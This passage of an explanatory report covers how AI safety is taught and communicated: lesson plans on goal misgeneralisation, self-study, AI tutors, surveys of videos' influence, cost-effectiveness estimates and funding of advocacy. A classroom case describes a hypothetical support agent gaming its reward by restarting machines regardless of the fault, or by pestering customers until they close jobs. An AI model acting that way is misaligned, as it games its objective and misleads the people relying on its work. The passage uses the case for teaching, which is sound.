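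Some students watch the video and skip the reading. Nobody seems to have counted them, but teachers expect the problem. Harvard's course assigned a lot of reading, which the staff "lightly enforced", and Rinberg would enforce it a bit more next time. Barak had students comment on the papers in a shared online tool before class. Many, though not all, wrote substantive comments, and seeing what confused them helped with planning lectures. Wang gives 5% of the marks for a weekly reading log. AI Safety UCI (2026), a student programme at UC Irvine, has people read during the meeting, with dinner, instead of assigning homework. This may be the most realistic approach for volunteers, although it limits the reading to what fits in an evening.

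### A 90-minute session

*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, an early outline, describes 90-minute meetings for groups of four to six people with a facilitator, and many groups still have about that long. The plan below fits that time and uses Miles's video *We Were Right! Real Inner Misalignment* and its source, the CoinRun paper by Langosco and colleagues. Nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

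| Minutes | What students do |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Write down how a machine could end up with the wrong goal when its designers rewarded the right one. |
| 5–20 | Watch the video. The teacher pauses it before the coin moves, and everyone writes a prediction. |
| 20–25 | With the video closed, write what the agent did and what that shows. |
| 25–45 | Read the paper's abstract and its CoinRun experiment. Find one condition that Miles shortened or left out, and one place where he sounds more or less certain than the researchers. |
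| 45–65 | In pairs, diagnose both versions of the new case below. |
| 65–80 | Compare answers, then argue about whether the agent in the film has a goal or just a habit. |
| 80–90 | Alone, invent a third case, name the failure and say what observation would prove the diagnosis wrong. Hand it in. |

The new case is about an AI agent that handles computer faults for a company's customers. In version A, the agent earned a reward whenever an engineer confirmed that the fault was fixed. Every repair in training also happened to include restarting the machine. Now the agent restarts machines and closes the job, whether or not the fault is fixed. In version B, the agent earned a reward whenever the customer closed the job, and it has learned to ask so many questions that customers give up.

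Version B is goal misspecification because the reward was for the wrong thing. Version A looks like goal misgeneralisation, but a student may reasonably object that the agent could just be bad at diagnosing new faults. Misgeneralisation means that a system stays capable but pursues something else, so the pair should suggest a test, such as asking the agent to diagnose the fault without letting it restart anything. If it can name the right repair but still restarts the machine when it can, incompetence is a poor explanation.

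Stanford offers a livelier exercise on written goals for groups that have already covered CoinRun. A red team takes an instruction, such as maximising the well-being of all sentient beings, and looks for a way to obey it with terrible results. A blue team then rewrites the instruction to close the loophole while keeping the original intention. Students soon find that each fix tends to open another loophole. The exercise goes well with the specification gaming video.

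The papers handed in at the end matter more than the discussion, because two confident people can easily carry a group. If the papers show that half the class confuses the two failures, the teacher knows what to cover next week.

### Studying alone

Someone without a class has to find the material as well as learn it. *AISafety.com*, a volunteer directory, lists courses and includes a reading guide from AISafety.info. Manek's *External Resources* is one self-taught learner's list. The items it marks as essential include 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra series, a transformer walkthrough, BlueDot's courses and two chapters of ARENA. It gives a lower rating, "important", to an essay arguing that interpretability won't reliably detect deceptive AI. That ranking is natural for anyone who studies alone, because working through a tutorial feels more like progress than reading criticism does.

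The sequence below has a check after each step. After a failed check, returning to the source is usually better than rewatching the video, because rewatching mostly makes the video more familiar.

1. **Learn the machinery.** Watch the 3Blue1Brown chapters that MAIA recommends. Then draw a transformer from memory and explain what training changes. If an arrow in the drawing has no explanation, that is the gap.
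2. **Take one idea from a video to its source.** Before opening the source, write down everything you remember, then what confused you and what you doubt. Lens Academy uses this order for its readings. Correct the notes in another colour, so that the mistakes stay visible.
3. **Apply it.** Invent a case, then change one fact so that the diagnosis changes. If you can't find such a fact, you have probably learned the example and not the idea.
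4. **Read a critic.** Write the objection in a form that the critic would accept, and say which step of the argument it attacks. The AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook from the French centre CeSIA, can help to place both sides in the wider field.
5. **Try it on a model.** Do an ARENA exercise, or label a feature on Neuronpedia, and write a prediction before running anything.
6. **Come back after a month.** Answer your own questions from steps 2 and 3 without notes, and search for newer results before trusting any number.

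Learners have to mark their own work, which is difficult. A friend who knows nothing about AI can help with step 3 by asking why the changed fact matters. An online group is better for step 4. The Lens participant, who had mostly studied alone before, had lacked someone to point out misunderstandings and a reason to keep going each week. Lens paired each student with a partner who checked that the reading was done, and two strangers on a forum could easily do the same.

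### When an AI tutor helps

An AI tutor can do some of the marking. *Superintelligence risk education that scales*, by the small team behind Lens Academy, argues that most AI safety courses measure whether someone opened an article, not whether they can explain it. On Lens's platform, a student reads a passage or watches a clip, explains it to the tutor in their own words, and then works with the tutor to improve the explanation. One participant used the tutor mostly for unfamiliar terms and difficult passages, and liked not having to leave the page. At the time of the announcement, Lens's first group had only 20 students, and no test results seem to be public.

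The same tool can easily replace the student's own thinking. If it summarises the paper before she has tried to recall it, or supplies the new case and the objection, she ends up with good notes but doesn't know whether she could have written them herself. Leiden University describes assistants designed to keep some "friction" in the work, so that students still have to solve the problem themselves. With an ordinary chatbot, the student has to add the friction herself, by writing an answer before asking for criticism or by asking for a fresh case without its solution.

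University rules on AI mostly address honesty rather than understanding. The Daily Californian (2026) found 18 Berkeley classes with a policy that allows limited use of AI, and many courses require students to disclose how they used it. But a student can disclose that a chatbot explained a paper and still not understand it. Barak encourages students to use AI as much as they can and expects more ambitious projects in return. Harvard's assignments addressed understanding more directly. Students had to reproduce a published result and then add a meaningful variation, because a coding agent can often rerun existing code without the student learning much. Rinberg suspects that AI tools may soon make the variation too easy as well.

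A tutor's approval is also weak evidence on disputed questions. The tutor may accept a fluent answer that gets the paper wrong, which the student can check by finding the sentence in the paper that supports her answer. The tutor may also repeat the view of whichever book the course is built on, so she can ask it to name the strongest critic and then read that critic's work directly.

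## What surveys say about viewers' careers and opinions

Video makers mostly rely on surveys to find out whether anyone went into AI safety because of them. These surveys can measure first contact (where someone first heard of the subject), influence (what they credit with moving them towards it) and counterfactual effect (the difference the video made to what they would otherwise have done). Influence can be strong while the counterfactual effect is small. For example, a commenter in *August 25 EA newsletter poll* (2025) writes that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, "has clearly helped me", but sees a decent chance of having ended up in AI safety anyway.

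### Two figures about Robert Miles

In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a group that helped people get into the field, ran a survey on career obstacles. In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, one of the organisers estimated that half of the respondents came from Miles's audience. The organiser based this on when the replies arrived, presumably because they jumped after Miles shared the link, and says the team spread the survey as widely as it could. AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses* invited anyone to take part. The estimate doesn't show that Miles brought half of the newcomers into the field, because the same method would have put his share near zero if he had never mentioned the survey, even though his influence would have been the same.

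About 120 people from industry and academia answered one of the questions, so the estimate still suggests that dozens of Miles's viewers cared enough about the field to fill in a careers questionnaire. The organiser also recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed. That range is too wide to quote as a statistic, but even 20% would be a good reason to put links under a video.

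The other figure comes from an informal poll that Marcus Abramovitch ran for the cost-effectiveness estimate. All of the about 50 people he asked named Miles first. Abramovitch messaged four acquaintances who work in AI safety and asked the rest in person, at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social evening called Taco Tuesday. He asked some for their favourite AI safety creator and others which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Neither question was about careers. One of the video makers he assessed objected that such questions favoured Miles, who for years had been practically the only AI safety YouTuber. Abramovitch accepted that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety.

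The poll is good evidence that Miles is the best-known name in that group. Three people also told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This detail is quoted less often, and three is a small number, but it bears more directly on whether the videos influence careers.

### What the larger surveys ask

The 2024 Effective Altruism Survey has the best public figures on first contact, although they cover where people first heard of effective altruism, not AI safety. More than a thousand people each chose one source from a list. Personal contacts came first with 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 15.8% and books, articles and blog posts with 12.7%. Only 2% of men and 0.4% of women chose a video other than a TED talk. These figures predate the AI in Context films, and the categories overlap, since someone who discovered 80,000 Hours through a sponsored YouTube video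 could have chosen either 80,000 Hours or video.

This survey's results also depend on who shared the link to it. About 18.5% of respondents had come through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowered the charity's share of first contacts from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share of people who called it important for getting involved from 59.2% to 53.2%. Excluding people referred by the blog Astral Codex Ten lowered its share of first contacts from 8.4% to 4.6%. Nobody seems to have published a similar check for Miles and the AI Safety Support survey.

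MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, surveys its former fellows. *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers 123 replies from the third quarter of 2025. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that their view of what MATS did for them is not a controlled estimate. Still, an earlier MATS survey comes closer than most to addressing what would have happened without the programme. Alumni reported whether it had sped up an outcome by more than six months, improved the outcome's quality, or possibly determined whether it happened at all. Video makers could use similar wording to survey their viewers.

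| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, 2021 | Anyone interested, about 120 on one question | Career obstacles and what would help | About half came from Miles's audience, judging by timing |
| Abramovitch, 2025 | About 50 people, mostly in San Francisco | Favourite AI safety creator, or which ones they watch | Everyone named Miles first |
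| Effective Altruism Survey, 2024 | More than 1,000 people | Where they first heard of effective altruism | 2% of men, 0.4% of women |
| MATS alumni, 2025 | 123 former fellows | Their work since, and what MATS contributed | No public figure |

BlueDot and AI Safety Camp don't seem to have published a share for video either. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* asked people already engaged in the field how they were first exposed to it. The survey was expected to get about 100 replies, but its results are hard to find. 80,000 Hours asked in one of its user surveys how people had first heard of effective altruism. Sponsored mentions on YouTube and in newsletters seemed to be among the most common answers under "Other", but the analyst had only skimmed those answers.

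80,000 Hours measures some of its other work much more closely than its videos. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, on late 2025, reports a survey of 91 organisations that found about 181 new placements through its job board, but gives little more than a view count for the MechaHitler film. Messinger says her team lacks good data on who watches or whether viewers change what they do. She estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. 80,000 Hours cut its spending on YouTube sponsorships and paid adverts after an internal analysis of their impact, so there is presumably some evidence about what they achieve.

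### Why a survey of the field overstates a channel's effect

When 80,000 Hours was choosing YouTubers to sponsor, it asked its own readers what they watched. It reasoned in *What YouTube channels do you watch* that if people in its target audience watch a creator, the creator's wider audience is probably a good fit. This is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but a channel can be popular with people in a field even if almost none of its viewers ever join that field.

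Suppose a channel has a million viewers and the field has 500 people, of whom 140 watched the channel. Sixty of the 140 first heard of AI safety there, and 100 call it a main influence. Most of them, though, were machine-learning students who already worried about AI, and 100 of the 140 would have joined without it. The channel therefore added 40 people. (All these numbers are invented.)

| What one counts | People | Per 100,000 viewers |
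|---|---|---|
| Work in the field and watched the channel | 140 | 14 |
| Call it a main influence | 100 | 10 |
| First heard of AI safety there | 60 | 6 |
| Joined only because of it | 40 | 4 |

A survey of everyone in the field would correctly report that 28% had watched the channel and 20% credited it. But attributing the careers of all 100 people who credit the channel to its influence would overstate its effect per viewer by a factor of 2.5, and counting all 140 people in the field who had watched it would overstate the effect by a factor of 3.5. The survey results can't be used to correct either error because they exclude the 999,860 viewers who didn't enter the field.

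A survey can overstate a channel's reach if the channel advertises it, because viewers are then more likely than others to respond. Suppose 140 of the 500 people in a field, or 28%, watch the channel. If 60% of those viewers respond and 20% of everyone else does, the respondents will be 84 viewers and 72 others, and the channel will appear to have reached 54% of the field.

Self-reports can also understate a video's influence, since someone who saw it at fifteen may credit the course they took at twenty. Forty extra researchers in a field of 500 would be an excellent result for one channel.

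### The 79% figure

Opinions are easier to study than careers because a researcher can ask about them straight away. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts about AI risk, which took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 21% said they were much more concerned.

Wilson tested four texts and no videos. Twenty of the readers were his friends and family, who almost certainly knew what answers he hoped for. He didn't measure readers' concern beforehand but asked them how the reading had affected it, which encourages people to report a change. There was no control group, because every reader got an argument for AI risk, and he didn't contact anyone later.

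Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size (Cohen's *f* = 0.228), which measures how much the four texts differed in their effect on readers. He takes it as evidence that the material moved people, but *f* would be zero if all four texts had moved every reader equally, however strongly. The differences he found could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.179), including the one that matters most to film-makers, that a story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of instrumental convergence did worst.

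### Studies with a measurement beforehand

For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, surveyed 500 American and Dutch participants before and after they read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but their content differed, and one especially successful clip featured Stephen Hawking, so the difference may not be due to format.

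Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, a follow-up with 350 Americans, found that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the item. Neither study had a control group or contacted participants again later.

Opinion also shifts outside experiments. When participants were asked to list three possible causes of human extinction, about 7% mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12% did in April 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a share of 24% in a later poll of 300 people. A film-maker who surveyed the same viewers a year apart would need a comparison group to separate the film's effect from that of the news.

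A live event is a closer parallel to a long film with some counterarguments in it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares gave a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin raised objections in the conversation that followed. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that is only one step on a scale with seven answers. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer.

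Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of real belief updating. It could equally be an illusion of understanding, since an hour is long enough to hear an argument but not to find its weaknesses. The survey had no control group or later follow-up, and one of its two authors was the speaker. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't persuaded.

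*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained greater. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses this result against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The experiments are the best evidence here that a message can change opinions, but headlines are very different from half-hour films.

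### Lasting effects and actions

Changes in opinion often fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with a chatbot remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a much steeper drop. An AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again. For human persuaders, the effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Both papers studied conversations. The effect of a film that people choose to watch may last longer, but these results are not evidence that it does.

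People also do less than they intend to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), on how to mobilise the public about AI, names *An Inconvenient Truth* and *Cowspiracy* among the documentaries that have raised an issue's profile. *Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat* reports on randomised trials of a professionally made film against eating meat. The film raised the share of people who intended to cut down from 20% to 68%. But in a separate trial, designed to discourage people from giving the answer the researchers wanted, reported consumption 12 days later was practically the same with or without the film.

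### A study that would settle the matter

An experiment on a general audience is unlikely to measure effects on careers directly. In the example above, 100 of a million viewers would have joined the field anyway and 140 did. A trial would need about 1.2 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A trial could instead recruit computing students and count applications to a safety course. Researchers with no stake in the film would publish their plan, then randomly assign students to watch the film before its release, read a written version, or watch an equally long film about something else. If 5% of students would normally apply within six months and the film raised that to 8%, about 1,100 students in each group would be enough to detect the difference, or 1,500 to allow for some dropping out of the trial.

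The researchers would ask everyone's opinion before the film, straight after it, and again one month and six months later. They should also ask students to set out the argument and the best objection to it, because concern could rise whether the film explained the argument well or just frightened people. They should count applications from the course's records, with permission, rather than rely on what students say they intend to do. Some students in the comparison group would see the film once it was out, which would make its effect look slightly smaller than it was.

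Researchers have already done parts of this on real platforms. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, about 967,000 YouTube users watched a short video advert about manipulation, and a random 30% of the treatment group got a test question within 24 hours. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, researchers used adverts on Twitter, showed a comparison group a video about how children learn, and tracked what people later posted.

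Courses could improve the career evidence with little effort by asking on their application forms where people first heard of AI safety, what influenced them most, and what they would probably be doing if they had never come across that. They should publish the answers from all applicants, since those who got in are a more selective group, and video makers should publish their viewer numbers alongside the answers.

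## Who pays for the materials, and where teaching becomes advocacy

Funders have so far paid for these materials without evidence of that quality. The materials are free to use, so donors, advertisers and sponsors cover the costs. Many of the donors already have a firm view about how dangerous AI is.

### The grants behind two channels

Rational Animations' largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Its first two grants to Rational Animations, in November 2021, totaled $285,000, and it gave another $1 million in May 2023.

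The next grant, from February 2024, appears in two amounts because the funder revised it. Open Philanthropy first announced €2,740,000 (about $2.98 million) over two years. The latest figure, in Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024), is half that, €1,370,000 (about $1.5 million). With the revised figure, the grants total about $2.78 million. The original announcements add up to $4.27 million, which is more than 50% too high.

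Marcus Abramovitch, who gathered the costs for *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, also found $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund. He hadn't found the sources of the remaining roughly $1.2 million of the channel's $4.4 million.

The grants funded animation on subjects including AI risk, rationality and effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's stated aim was to build the community of people trying to reduce global catastrophic risks. That is a legitimate aim for a charity, but it isn't quite the same as education. A teacher would have succeeded if a viewer fully understood the argument and rejected it, but a funder who wanted more people working on the problem would not.

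Robert Miles has had much less. Abramovitch found about $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, spread over three years.

Some of these donors also have a financial interest in the subject. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). Political groups backed by other AI companies accuse the safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, told the newspaper that helping the companies isn't the motive, but he sees a real risk that many people in the movement are "too cozy" with them. If he is right, viewers should worry about videos omitting criticism of AI companies at least as much as about videos making alarming claims.

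### Paying people to become AI communicators

For about a decade, wealthy donors mostly tried to persuade universities, think tanks and governments. Recently they have also begun to fund media for mass audiences. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, started a digital media programme in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026. The programme plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form, and at that rate it would take less than four years to match everything Rational Animations has ever spent.

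The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco, trains people who might apply for such money. Singh, one of its founders, reports that the first round chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. Over eight weeks between January and March 2026, they made more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views. That is about three pieces per fellow per week and an average of 27,000 views per piece. A view of a short clip may last only a few seconds, so the total isn't comparable with views of a half-hour film. The average for one fellow, Mateus De Sousa, rose from 20,000 views per video to 200,000.

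These are the founder's figures, and they don't measure what anyone learned. The fellows' audiences grew, but some were already growing, and there is no comparison with the applicants Frame turned down. That comparison would be quite easy to make because follower counts are public.

The Inquirer reports that fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as human extinction. Janet Oganah, for example, mainly posts about AI and jobs. The rule restricted their subject matter but left them free to reach their own conclusions. The prospect of later work created a subtler pressure, since 60% of the fellows went on to get funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations that included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and BlueDot. A fellow who decided that the risk of extinction was exaggerated would probably have found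 fewer of those organisations willing to fund or work with them.

The second round, with 14 fellows, ran for ten weeks from September 2026. Several had placements at organisations including MATS and the Center for AI Safety. Singh had advertised such placements to safety groups as a way to "amplify your messages", which is what public relations does. The work may still be accurate and useful, but the audience should know which organisation the presenter is working with.

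### Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

Donors who want to compare channels need some common measure. Abramovitch and Austin Chen, of the funding platform Manifund, proposed one in 2025. It starts from viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person, and adjusts them with three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m

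- *Q*a is for the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or talent counts for more.
- *Q*f is for fidelity, meaning how well an important message gets across. The average Miles video counts as 1. If you would give up one minute of Miles for two minutes of another channel, that channel gets 0.5.
- *Q*m is for the message itself. It runs from 1, for the message you most want people to hear, to −1 for its opposite.

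Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure per dollar. The cost includes the makers' unpaid time, valued at the salary they think they could earn, and any income from adverts and sponsors is subtracted from the total.

For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He had no figure for the total cost, so he assumed an annual cost of roughly $100,000, the size of the grants, for all of Miles's ten years or so on YouTube. That gives $1 million, or 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. Miles's videos are the standard for fidelity, so *Q*f is 1, and Abramovitch also gave the message the full score. The audience weight of 12 alone raises the result to about 380.

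Small changes to the assumptions make a big difference:

| Assumption for Miles | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| No weights | 32 |
| Audience weight of 12 | 379 |
| Audience weight of 4, as for Rational Animations | 126 |
| Weight of 12, and people watch 20% of each video instead of 33% | 230 |
| Weight of 12, counting only the $300,000 in known grants as the cost | 1,264 |

Abramovitch's range for good channels is 150 to 300, so Miles is slightly below it, inside it or far above it, depending on the row.

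The unweighted figure is more useful because it can be compared with other ways of buying attention. Paying people the average world wage of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8, as does a Super Bowl advert before adjusting for the American audience. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video. Miles's figure of 32 minutes per dollar is three or four times as high, and his viewers chose to watch.

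### Objections, and what the estimators replied

The first complaints were about data. Michaël Trazzi, who made the SB 1047 documentary and posts clips on TikTok, wrote that the estimate of his TikTok viewing was too low by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch replied that he had asked Trazzi for viewer-minutes and received views, and that $26,000 was the right cost because he had counted unpaid weeks of work for everyone. Trazzi did not dispute the cost further and supplied the viewer-minutes, about 4.15 million, which makes 160 per dollar before weighting, compared with 18 in the estimate.

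Trazzi found another mistake in the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The 17 million views were for the institute's whole channel, and by his count the podcast had about 1 million. Most of the rest came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Abramovitch accepted that this entry was very uncertain. He and Chen had decided to publish early and correct the numbers in public, which is defensible for a first attempt. But a donor who read only the first version would have seen a badly wrong ranking for at least one creator.

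The weights are harder to correct because there is nothing to check them against. Trazzi's YouTube channel got a combined weight of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's, although one of its most popular videos is an interview with Miles. Trazzi's own estimate was 2.7. He had an obvious interest in a higher number, as any creator would, but Abramovitch based his number on his own viewing and conversations. Abramovitch had considered using income as a stand-in for audience quality, which would give the average American a 7, but he and Chen dropped the idea partly because they would rather reach a poor computing student at MIT than a moderately successful property developer in Miami.

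Abramovitch responds that everyone should enter their own weights in the public spreadsheet, which helps by making the disagreement visible. Some results also hold despite the disagreement. For example, Rational Animations came eighth with or without the weights, because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

Chen had a stake in the answer too. He and Abramovitch opened their post by saying that Manifund might put more money into video, perhaps through a fellowship for creators, and Chen went on to co-found Frame. They also warned against moving large amounts of money because of the post. Chen's stake doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to want the next estimate from someone else.

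### Minutes, actions and learning

The deeper objection is that minutes are the wrong measure. Michael Dickens, a commenter, suspected that a person's hundredth minute of viewing matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the difference was too small to overturn the results, and pointed out that people rarely act after a one-minute clip but sometimes do after a long podcast or a book.

Trazzi took this as a concession that action was the real goal. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, he proposed multiplying views by the share that lead to a successful "call to action", a request that viewers do something. His best example is a video by the channel Siliconversations on how to email a politician in 17 seconds, using a tool made by ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. Some people may have sent several,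 so this isn't the share of viewers who acted. Rational Animations' film with ControlAI had about 18 times as many views but, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, produced many fewer emails.

Counting emails makes sense for a campaign, but it is a worse measure of teaching than counting minutes, because the emails may come from people who couldn't explain what they were asking for. Neither formula accounts for whether the video is true, so a misleading film with a message the donor likes could get full marks for *Q*m and a good score for fidelity.

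A donor who cares about understanding could pay for a short test instead. In an invented example, two ten-minute videos cost $10,000 each, and everyone watches to the end. The first has 100,000 viewers and raises the share who can tell a misspecified goal from a misgeneralised one from 20% to 25%. The second has 40,000 viewers and raises it from 20% to 40%. The first gets 100 viewing minutes per dollar and the second only 40, but the first taught 5,000 people at $2 each, while the second taught 8,000 at $1.25 each.

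80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading, so the cost-effectiveness of its films is very uncertain. The AI 2027 film cost about 11 cents per hour watched, or between 34 cents and $34 for the equivalent of an hour of reading. For the MechaHitler film, the range is about $1.25 to $125. The charity says that even at the pessimistic end, video is cheap compared with other programmes it considers worthwhile. That may be right, but it depends on an hour of reading being worth as much as the charity thinks. When a reader from an animal charity asked what the films were meant to achieve, the team agreed that it had no final measure yet and called this its biggest open question.

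### Four questions about a video

Everyone who explains a danger hopes that the audience will take it seriously, so a wish to persuade can't be what separates advocacy from teaching. These questions work better:

1. **Disclosure.** Can viewers tell who paid without leaving the video?
2. **Editorial control.** Could the maker have reached the opposite conclusion and still been paid?
3. **Opponents.** Would a critic recognise their own best argument?
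4. **Call to action.** Does the video ask for something that only makes sense to people who accept its conclusion?

Miles's video on the CoinRun experiment is close to a pure explainer. The Long-Term Future Fund has published its reasons for supporting him, though viewers would have to look for them. A grant towards a presenter's time gives the funder little control over any one script, though a presenter who hopes for another grant can't ignore the funder completely. The video's weak point is its treatment of opponents, since Miles claims victory in the title, *We Were Right!*, before viewers have seen the evidence. But viewers can learn what the agent did, and check it in the paper, without accepting anything about future AI or doing anything afterwards.

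The film that Rational Animations made with ControlAI does well on disclosure, because the published script has both names in its title. But it does badly on control, because one of the people who published the script was Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, and it is hard to imagine the film concluding that the danger was small. The mistaken line about the founders of "every" top AI company also overstated the extent of agreement. The film ends with an appeal for ControlAI, which wants to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. Someone could accept every technical point in the film and still prefer regulation to a ban.

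That makes it openly labelled advocacy that includes some teaching. A teacher can still use it by stopping before the appeal and asking the class what a critic of a ban would say.

The AI 2027 film warns about the dangers of a race between AI companies, but its call to action directed some viewers to jobs at those companies. Soon after the film came out, a viewer followed its links to 80,000 Hours' careers pages and found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The pages also had advice about whether to work at such companies, but it was much less prominent. 80,000 Hours has long argued that safety work inside those companies can help, while the viewer thought that much of it had helped them release products.

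### When the script or the subject is paid for

ControlAI also pays established presenters because they reach far more people than its own YouTube channel. According to the Inquirer, all the videos on ControlAI's channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of Hank Green's science programme SciShow, sponsored by ControlAI, drew another 1.8 million.

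Green's position is unusual because he doesn't share the sponsor's view. He told the paper that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the argument seriously. He also pointed to unpaid interviews on his personal channel, including some with critics of AI companies' hype. This is some evidence of independence in Green's work as a whole, but a viewer may see only the sponsored episode, and it doesn't seem to be public who had the final say over its script. Control of the script matters more on SciShow, whose audience comes for settled science, than on a channel known for its opinions.

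In September 2026 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who explains science on YouTube, described an offer to promote AI doom. Established news outlets don't seem to have confirmed who made the offer or on what terms, so it is best treated as one person's account, not as proof of a wider campaign. The terms matter because funding an episode about AI risk and leaving the conclusion to her would resemble an ordinary sponsorship, while paying for a particular conclusion would fail the second question, however sincerely the sponsor believed it.

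### Campaigns for the AI industry

The other side has at least as much money. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported the launch of Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future (a super PAC is a fund that can spend without limit on elections). Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026).

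Build American AI is a type of nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found $500,000 from Leading the Future in official filings, but the sources of the rest of its money are not public. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that Build American AI had about $50 million in cash by August 2026. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety and transparency, is the same legal type of nonprofit. One of its leaders told Axios for *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that it had more than $50 million that April. Either sum is about 11 times the cost of everything Rational Animations has ever done.

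Build American AI's adverts ask people to help the American industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. Its supporters then sign petitions, phone congressional offices and write letters. ControlAI's email tool is similar. In both cases, a large number of messages shows that the group is good at collecting them, but is little evidence of how well the senders understand the policy.

In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic on 16 November 2026, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received hidden payments to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Dowdell traced at least two dozen such campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing company, which declined to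 comment.

He worked from the links in the posts. A typical post had a shortened link that opened the article through a tracking address, which recorded the influencer and campaign that had brought the reader. Many of the final links carried the tag "urban_legend", and no link named another company without also carrying that tag. WIRED had already connected Urban Legend to a link address that worked the same way. Under an archived contract from 2023, creators would receive a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up.

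This is strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the links, fairly good evidence that it paid the people who posted them, and much weaker evidence of who paid Urban Legend. Only one post disclosed that it was an advert and named Build American AI, which isn't enough to show that the group was behind all the campaigns. Three of the promoted articles even took a cautious line on AI. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) covered the same campaigns for the news site Cybernews the day after Dowdell's article, but it reported on Dowdell's investigation rather than conducting its own.

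Model Republic is not neutral either. It belongs to The Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry that was due to host one of Frame's fellows that same autumn to make videos about holding AI companies to account. Readers should know this as well as who paid for the posts. But Dowdell published his data, so sceptical readers can follow the links and check them.

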